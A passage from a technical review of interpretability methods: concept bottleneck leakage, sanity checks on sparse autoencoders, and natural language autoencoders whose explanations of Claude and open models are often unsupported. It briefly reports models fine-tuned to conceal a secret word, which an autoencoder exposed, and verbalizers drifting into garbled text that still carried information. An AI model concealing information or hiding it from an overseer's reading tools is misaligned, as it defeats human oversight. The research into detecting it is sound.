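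The concepts don't even need to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a boundary an image fell on. The table shows how accurately these concepts predicted whether the digit was even in images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
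| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given all the pixels reached 99%. With enough soft concepts, then, most of the relevant information gets through whatever the concepts are. Hard concepts are less prone to leakage, but they can still leak, since ten of them can together carry up to 10 bits. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also reports leakage with binary concepts.

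A third experiment left out a concept that the task required. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, and the label was "yes" if at least two were true. The model had coordinates for only two of them. Those two determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time; otherwise, the label depends on the missing concept and can only be guessed from the other two. The true values of the two concepts therefore supply 0.5 bits of the 1 bit needed, and no rule based on them can be right more than 75% of the time.

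A jointly trained model with two soft coordinates was right more than 90% of the time. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, was 0.999, while a model using only the true values of the two concepts could reach at most 0.875. Each coordinate also contained information about the missing concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabelled coordinate, hoping it would capture the missing concept and keep information about it out of the two labelled coordinates. The labelled coordinates still predicted the missing concept, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The unlabelled one had an average AUC of 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, which they interpreted as a failure to align with the missing concept. This average is hard to interpret, because nothing fixes the sign of an unlabelled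 coordinate, and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The leakage in the labelled coordinates is better evidence that adding the third coordinate didn't work.

### Measuring the leak in bits

In 2025, two groups proposed scores for leakage based on mutual information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms of leakage that Parisini and colleagues, among others, distinguish. Let C_i be the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i the model's representation of it, and Y the label. Task leakage occurs when

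I(Ĉ_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)

so that the score carries more information about the label than the concept itself does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)

so that the score for one concept carries too much information about another. This second form resembles what disentanglement scores penalise, except that it allows for concepts that really are related, such as fur and whiskers.

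Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts together and define leakage as

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

or how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows every true concept. In the experiment with the missing concept, H(Y|C) is 0.5 bits. If the scores settle the label completely, the leakage is also 0.5 bits.

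The two approaches can disagree. Suppose four equally common classes differ in colour and shape, and the only concept is colour. If a badly trained coordinate follows shape instead, it carries 1 bit about the class, just as colour does, so the first inequality shows no task leakage. The conditional version gives 1 bit of leakage, which seems the better answer.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate this leakage with two classifiers, like the paired probes in the previous section. One is given only the true concepts, and the other is also given the scores. Their main test used artificial data, in which some of the input numbers determined the true concepts and others leaked into the scores by a fixed formula. As they moved more inputs into the first group, the estimate fell in nearly every setting, as it should. The test checked only the direction of the change, not whether the number of bits was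 right. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage. This happened often with random forests. In a preliminary test with trained models, also on artificial data, a higher λ gave less leakage.

No person judged any of these codes, so the claim that a high score means worse interpretability rests on the argument about misleading labels. That argument is strong for a case like "fur: 0.95", but it doesn't show how many leaked bits a reader would notice or be harmed by.

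### Giving the remainder its own channel

Hard concepts remove the spare decimals, but the models that use them tend to be less accurate. Havasi and colleagues trace the difference to two causes. One is that the concepts may not contain everything in the image that bears on the label. They measure this with a completeness score,

I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

which is 1 if the concepts capture all the relevant information in the input X. In the missing-concept experiment it is 0.5, assuming that the input determines the label.

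The other cause is that the usual first stage predicts each concept separately. Suppose it gives fur and scales a probability of 50% each because it can't tell which an animal has. A hard model draws combinations of 0s and 1s from these probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. A quarter of the draws will have both fur and scales, and another quarter will have neither. Havasi and colleagues fix this by predicting the concepts in order, with each prediction depending on the concepts already drawn.

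A side channel of binary concepts, which the model learns without labels, supplies the missing information. Users can see that these concepts have no agreed meaning and can switch them off. When they do, a small extra network fills in likely values using only the named concepts, so the prediction no longer depends on anything else in the image. With both changes, hard models became competitive with soft ones in accuracy, and were much better at predicting concepts and responding to corrections.

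Koh and colleagues had also considered a side channel, but warned that it might carry information about the named concepts. Correcting one of those concepts would then change only part of the information about it that the model uses.

### When a true correction gives a wrong answer

Leakage can cause an accurate correction to make the model's prediction wrong. The dog in the table above scores 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and the model correctly identifies it as a dog. If a user sees that the animal has fur and sets that score to 1.00, the change overwrites the digits that encoded the answer. Fur now has the higher score, so the model changes its answer to "cat".

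Koh and colleagues saw a mild version of this on the X-rays. Correcting just two concepts usually cut the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a jointly trained model with a low λ, replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Independent training gave the most accurate model when all the concepts were corrected, but a slightly less accurate one when none were. Its second stage was trained on true labels, so it did not rely on leaked information.

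These corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from people. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species don't always look alike. A person would also have to decide which scores need correcting, and leakage could make that harder by changing the scores for reasons unrelated to the concepts they're named after.

### The case for leaving some leakage in

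Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that can use only those concepts will be inaccurate. With 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, with 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 concepts, identified 73.3%. Its concept scores were almost as accurate (average AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%), and it responded better to corrections.

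Several other leaky models, including a large hybrid trained in the usual way, almost stopped responding to corrections when the concept list was incomplete. The successful hybrid was trained with an extra loss term, the label loss computed after replacing all the concept scores with their true values. This term trains the second stage on corrected concepts and encourages the model to store any further information where a correction won't erase it.

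Let R be the part of the code that corrections do not change. Under some assumptions, Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising the new term is the same as maximising I(Y;R|C). This is almost the quantity that Makonnen and colleagues treat as a defect. The difference is that "benign" leakage must stay out of the part of the code that represents the named concepts.

To check whether the hybrid still used the concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in the hybrid and in the independently trained model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independently trained models with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the independently trained model.

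This is good evidence that the named concepts kept their role, but it doesn't show that they explain the hybrid's predictions. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come largely from the unlabelled units, and a person who sees only the 22 scores can't tell why the model predicted one species rather than another with the same scores. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial and replies that the independent model's explanation would be no fuller. That seems right if the extra information is in unlabelled units, but it is less convincing if the information is in the decimals of a score labelled "fur", because the label then also misleads the reader.

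Espinosa Zarlenga uses the field's usual proxies for interpretability, including how well a model responds to corrections. One of the experiments suggests a limit to that measure. An ordinary network, trained with the new loss term but not trained to make its scores match the concepts, learned to respond to corrections of 22 of its units. Those units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of only 81%, so a model can respond well to corrections even when its own scores predict the concepts much less well.

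## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction, automated scores and real features

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the labels before training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its units from a model's activations without labels, and people or language models describe the units afterwards. Researchers hoped that SAEs would find concepts that don't match any single neuron.

The idea is older than language models. According to Barez and colleagues, early neuroscientists proposed that brains represent information with sparse, interpretable signals. When researchers broke natural images down on the same principle, the pieces were surprisingly similar to what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

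### Why a limit on active units should find features

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation x into a much longer code z, often with 16 to 64 times as many numbers, most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + Σ z_j d_j

where b is a constant and d_j is the direction that belongs to unit j. The directions together form the dictionary. The standard training objective minimises

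E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|]

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes the entries of z towards zero. Newer designs limit the active units more directly. TopK keeps the k largest entries for every input, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, and JumpReLU sets any entry below a learned threshold to zero. L0 is the average number of active units per input.

Sparse autoencoders were expected to work because, if superposition holds, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, drawn from many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Suppose two features are at right angles and only one is ever active at a time. A dictionary with those two directions can rebuild every activation with one unit. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, every activation needs two units, and using only one loses half its squared length. As with the rotated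 vision layers, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well without a limit on units, so we have to limit them to one unit to see the difference.

A sparse autoencoder could succeed in several senses. It could reconstruct activations accurately, which makes its code informative about them. People might be able to say what each unit responds to. Or its directions could be the features that the model itself computes with, which matters most to anyone who wants to explain or change what the model does.

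An SAE's reconstruction can be accurate in more than one sense. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, count an SAE as faithful if the language model still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces the activation, without considering whether the units are understandable. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equally sparse codes but preserve different properties for a linear probe. Changing the training objective reduced the distortion of such properties in GPT-2 reconstructions by about 11% without increasing squared error. A similar change on another model did not make concepts easier to find in a few units.

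### Looking for 3,200 known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's real features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features, and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained four kinds of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Each SAE's number of units and L0 matched the true values. To measure recovery, they compared each true feature with the most similar direction in the dictionary.

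When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained at least two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). In the more realistic version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as common as the rarest. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

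So autoencoders with the same explained variance can differ fivefold in feature recovery. The TopK result also shows that ordinary training could find the features, at least when they were equally common, so an impossible task does not explain why the other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that TopK's strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

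They dismiss TopK's advantage as an artifact of the simplified data, because on a real language model a trained TopK SAE scores little better than versions with random parts. But they mainly argue that those scores can't detect real features. If they're right, the scores aren't evidence that TopK missed those features.

An appendix also complicates the claim about reconstruction. On a second synthetic benchmark, with correlated features, TopK again did best, with an average similarity to the true features of 0.64 with 20 active units and 0.83 with 100. The other designs had between 0.31 and 0.50. Across all eight SAEs, explained variance and similarity had a rank correlation of 0.98, so the SAEs that explained more variance nearly always matched the true features better. But high explained variance did not guarantee high similarity, since one SAE explained 89% of the variance with a similarity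 of only 0.49.

### Why a wrong dictionary can reconstruct better

The first of those tests used independent features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when features are correlated and an SAE's L0 is too low, the training objective can favour a wrong dictionary. The paper's toy models have 5 and 50 features, but two features are enough to show why.

Suppose a model represents cooking and vegetables as two features, with perpendicular unit vectors c and v as their directions. Of 100 inputs, 30 contain both features, where we would expect 16 if they were independent. The SAE has two units but can use only one per input. The table compares the true dictionary with one that replaces v with a blend of c and v.

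| Input | Number | Error per input, c and v | Error per input, c and (c + v)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and vegetables | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetables only | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total error | | 30 | 5 |

The total variance is 48, so the true dictionary explains 38% of it and the wrong one explains 90%. The blended unit is active exactly when vegetables are present, so the description "vegetables" would predict its activity perfectly. But its direction is half cooking, so using it to make a model write about vegetables would also push the model towards cooking. If the SAE could use two units per input, the true dictionary would have no error and would reconstruct the inputs better than the wrong one.

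In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's five-feature model, two features were active on average, and lowering L0 from 2 to 1.8 was enough to make training move away from the correct dictionary, even when it started there. In their 50-feature model, 11 features were active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary. With L0 at 11 the SAE found every feature, and with L0 too high it still found many. They also proved that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error.

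They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Their evidence from a real model is indirect. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, single units best predict known concepts at the L0 their method recommends. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found the same kind of merging when an SAE has fewer units than the model has features. They consider such a shortage of units almost certain for language models.

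The correct L0 may not be enough in practice. The 50-feature model had 100 dimensions, so every feature could have a direction at right angles to the rest. In the test with 3,200 features, they had to overlap, and three of the four designs failed even with the correct L0.

### How random is the best baseline?

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and used four scores to compare them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The first score was explained variance. The second was an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity from a written description. The third, sparse probing, picks the unit that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and tests how accurate that one unit is. The fourth, causal editing, transfers some of the code for "Tokyo"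 to "Paris" and tests whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

The headline results look bad for SAEs because partly random versions scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single partly random version achieved all four scores. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active units.

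| Version | What stays random | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each direction | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Weights that decide when a unit is active | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The strongest baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, is also the least random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which leaves room for a learned part of length up to 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a direction has essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but the learned part can still raise the similarity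 to about 0.6. When they raised the required similarity with the starting value to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the causal editing score to 0.68, while sparse probing hardly changed.

The frozen decoder isn't entirely random either, because the researchers drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations. More importantly, both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. An automated interpretability score depends only on when a unit is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer test of this score, and it did much worse. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's units scored above 0.7, while trained units averaged 0.90.

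The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than that. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and on Llama a broken baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. On those activations, the test can barely distinguish a good SAE from a useless one.

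Trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, with only three runs of each version. The claim that the baselines match them is therefore too strong. But random directions can score 0.69 on sparse probing, so a score of 0.72 means much less than it would on its own.

Other controls raise the same doubt. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A random model has learned no features, but its activations still reflect which words are in the text, which may be enough to make a unit look meaningful. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary read directly from the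 signs of one of Gemma 3-4B's weight matrices, with no further training. This dictionary matched trained SAEs on sparse probing at most of the layers tested, though it still draws on what the model learned.

### What an automated score leaves out

The details of an automated interpretability test affect what its score means. In *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, a language model judge predicts which of 14 passages, ten of them random, activate a unit. If the unit is rarely active, a judge that always answers "inactive" will be right about 71% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so the same strategy would score 50%.

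A partly wrong description can also pass. Zhang and Wang give the example of a unit that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If the description mentions only Socrates and no test passage mentions Los Angeles, the judge makes no mistakes. Instead of a yes-or-no test, Zhang and Wang ask the judge to rank three passages with low, medium and high activation. As a check, they wrote reversed descriptions of 80 artificial units, swapping what caused medium and high activation. The correct description scored higher than the reversed one for all 80 units on the ranking test, but for at most 22 on yes-or-no tests.

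The background section's evidence that automated scores agree with human judgments comes from small samples. The annotators in *C²R* judged only 30 units. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 units themselves, of which a third scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%. They rated most units as more interpretable than the language model did. The correlation with human scores depended on which model was the judge, ranging from 0.64 for a small Llama model to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

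People and language models can agree on a description of a unit that is still incomplete. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether units respond to new texts about the same concept. A language model wrote the texts, and annotators compared them with real examples for units with interpretability scores of at least 0.9. They judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the unit indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. A person who trusted the description would expect the unit to be active on texts where it isn't.

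Averaging over units can also hide a problem with the few units that account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang tested more than 28,000 units from over 600 SAEs and grouped them by their average share of the total activation. In the ranking test, where guessing would be right one time in six, the judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. This small gap varied by SAE design. It was more than 5 percentage points for TopK and BatchTopK, but slightly reversed for JumpReLU. On average, the units that contribute most to the reconstruction were slightly less interpretable, although they are the ones we should understand best.

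Dominant units were also more likely to have near-duplicate directions. In one SAE, one unit is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Even so, adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output. Each unit looks specific if we examine only the text that activates it, even though their effects are similar.

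### From describing a unit to using it

If a unit's description captures a feature the model uses, amplifying the unit should make the model write about that feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of L0. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with a steering score. For the steering score, they added a unit's direction to the activations while the model wrote, and a language model judged whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

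The interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time. Some of the link may come from L0, the average number of active units, which affects both scores. Among SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation was 0.17, and its interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active units but slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

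Wang and colleagues then selected the units that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by 53% over the best previous way of choosing units, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They describe calculating this correlation from the *improvement* in steering, so it doesn't necessarily mean that interpretability and final steering performance are unrelated.

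Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its effect. Ordinary text shows how the model's output varies with naturally occurring activations. An intervention can push the activations in a direction absent from those examples, where many different responses would be consistent with the same observations. In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the unit with the strongest statistical link to the answer hardly changed this probability, but removing the unit ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

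They chose that example afterwards, but the wider results are consistent with it. Across four models, they removed single units and compared the effect with two predictions. A calculation from the model's gradients predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe did so in 17% to 35%, apparently in part because it used only the last word's activation and so missed units that were active earlier.

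### Train again, get different units

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same SAE twice on the same data may yield different concepts and codes. If an SAE finds the model's own features, it should find the same ones each time it is trained.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction at 5 million was already close to that of the 500-million SAE. They then paired each smaller SAE's units with those of the 500-million SAE and counted the pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of units had such a match at 5 million, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For an older ReLU design, the share rose from 28% to 47%. Looser matches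 were often not meaningful. One paired a unit for medical topics with a unit for mathematical expressions and code.

Even these figures may overstate how much independent runs agree. In two of the three published examples, the matched units have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs shared a random starting point. Neurons, which some researchers returned to in 2026, have the advantage of staying the same when an SAE is retrained.

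In the same study, Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing training activations that were far apart instead of choosing them at random. This gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well.

### Where trained SAEs do better

Some tests do show a clear benefit from training. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE units to match corresponding items, such as formal mathematical statements or terms in different languages. The control had the same number of units and the same sparsity but a fully random encoder, making it more random than the soft-frozen baseline. The trained SAE was significantly better than this control in 16 of 17 comparisons. The control also did worse than the model's raw activations on every task, so sparsity alone can't explain the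 result.

A causal test can also separate trained SAEs from those with a frozen random decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on the part of a language model that identifies who receives something in a sentence. The SAEs with a frozen random decoder were markedly worse at controlling that part's behaviour through a few units.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives some evidence that SAEs partly recover the true features. On artificial data with 100 true features, a TopK SAE's dictionary scored 0.87 for similarity to the truth. A slower algorithm that started from this dictionary raised the score to 0.94 within 5 rounds. When it started from a random dictionary, which scored 0.30, it needed about 50 rounds. Starting from a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE helped less.

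Despite these benefits, SAE units aren't the best tool for finding a concept that someone can already label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested probes built on SAE units under four difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of data. According to the *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* review, ordinary logistic regression outperformed these probes on average in all four, though the SAE probes did better on some individual datasets.

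## Natural language autoencoders: explanations rewarded for reconstruction

Somebody has to describe a sparse autoencoder's units before a reader can understand them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) removes that step by using English text as the code. One model describes an activation in words, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards descriptions that make this possible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and applied it to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, presented it as a method that "does speak for itself". The method is probably the most direct test so far of whether more informative codes are more interpretable, because the code is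 readable from the start and training rewards it for being informative.

### From an activation to text and back

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation h inserted where a word's vector would go, and writes a text z. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads only z and turns its activation at the last token into ĥ(z), a guess at h. The method rescales activations to length 1, so the text only has to convey their direction.

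Training begins with a supervised stage because a plain copy of the model has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense when given one. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude isn't given the activation, so its lists are guesses based on the text. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance.

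The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes new texts, and each one earns

r(h,z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Training makes texts with higher rewards more likely, while a penalty keeps their style close to that of the supervised stage. The reconstructor learns from the new texts at the same time. After training, the NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

The reward is a stand-in for mutual information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward equals, up to scale and a constant, the log-probability of h under a simple distribution centred on ĥ(z). Its average therefore gives a lower bound on the information the text carries about the activation, much as Q's guesses did in InfoGAN.

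Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or its meaning to relate to the activation. In early runs without the supervised stage, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs don't seem to rely on this kind of hidden code, since paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

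### More informative and mostly unsupported

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on three Claude models, the texts became more informative during training, meaning that a reader could use them to answer more questions about the input or the model's behaviour. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% in accuracy at classifying the input for Claude Opus 4.6. Writing quality declined steadily, and the texts made false claims about the input, usually called confabulations, at a substantial, roughly constant rate.

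Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and used a language model as three separate judges. The utility judge received only the NLA's text and answered questions about the source (the passage that produced the activation) or about what the open model would do next. The support judge compared each claim with the source. The writing judge counted unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages.

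Their main measure of utility uses pairs of similar sources with different answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book, so an explanation that only mentions lending a book is no help. The separation is

log [p(correct answer | right explanation) / p(correct answer | explanation of the other source)]

It rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 nats after the supervised stage to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within a few hundred updates.

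These numbers are larger than the amount a reader learns. A choice between two equally likely answers involves only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of uncertainty. An appendix splits the separation into the benefit of the right explanation and the harm of the wrong one, each relative to no explanation. The benefit rose from 0.19–0.29 nats (roughly a third of a bit) to 0.31–0.49 nats (0.45–0.71 bits). The benefit estimates how much usable information the text contains for one reader, the judge. The rest of the separation, and most of its increase, came from the judge becoming more confidently wrong when given the other source's explanation. This is still evidence that the texts had become more specific.

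The support judge's results were much worse. The table shows these results for the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and how often the utility judge picked a passage's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Model | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
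| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One source gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two end much like "Grizzell", which might well help a reconstructor.

In the retrained NLAs, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Explained variance correlated with an index that averages the growth in both problems, at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't establish that better reconstruction requires more confabulation, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether it does. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points, so well over half the claims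 were already unsupported after the supervised stage.

Language models did nearly all the judging in this research. Lek and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check claims and noted that it made some mistakes. Language models were also the readers in the tests of usefulness, so those tests are only indirect evidence of what a person would understand.

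### Nearly the same score from false statements

Zhang and Turner (2026) tested the link between reconstruction and truth more directly in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* They trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B as usual. For a second NLA, they told Claude to make every statement in its lists false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in the NLAs' texts were true of the source.

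| Claude's lists | Stage | Explained variance | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | After supervised stage | 0.61 | 21% |
| Ordinary | After reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | After supervised stage | 0.33 | 0.08% |
| Deliberately false | After reinforcement learning | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The finished NLAs reconstruct almost equally well, but one produces true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. In the ordinary NLA, reconstruction improved while the share of true claims fell by nearly two thirds.

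Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons false text could work so well. First, a few true details might be enough. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the snippet's last word correctly. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of Claude's lists, which is about that word, still reached 0.67. Second, the falsehoods might follow a pattern the reconstructor can learn. When the source advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude traced the craft to fishing villages in Portugal, which is false but still points to a traditional craft.

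Reinforcement learning removed text that was useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every list, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 iterations. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it carried no information and used up part of a 150-token limit. A false statement that varies with the activation carries information, so the reward doesn't generally penalize it.

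These results come from one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did better. The source supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about other details. Its explained variance was lower, at 0.61, so the NLA with the better reconstruction again made less accurate claims, though the two NLAs describe very different models.

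### False about the text but right about the model

A claim in an NLA's explanation can be unsupported by the input and still reflect the model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of that line described a poem about a rabbit and gave "rabbit" as the final word. The input didn't mention a rabbit, so a judge comparing the explanation with it would mark this as false. But Opus usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the activation seems to have held that plan.

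To test this, the researchers replaced references to rabbits in the explanation with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but this worked only about half the time and some completions were odd.

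Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They applied an NLA to the difference between the activations of each fine-tuned model and those of its original, and this revealed the word in most cases. The word is a fact about the fine-tuned model, and comparing the explanation with the source text could not confirm it.

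Lek and colleagues partly allow for this by leaving out predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation, so their figure of over 75% covers only claims about the source. But the couplet shows that a verbalizer can express a plan as a false quotation, so some of those claims may still be informative about the model, though none of these studies measured how many.

### A true statement that earns nothing

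Lek and colleagues also found that the reward fails to measure some information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, as (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) or (0,−1). Identifying the direction takes 2 bits. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, so it supplies 1 bit.

The reconstructor must output a single vector u of length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit the statement, the expected squared error is 2 − 2u·μ, which is 2 − 2‖μ‖ for the best u. For "horizontal", left and right cancel, so μ is zero. A reconstructor that guesses "right" has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. With no statement, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

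| Statement | Information | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|
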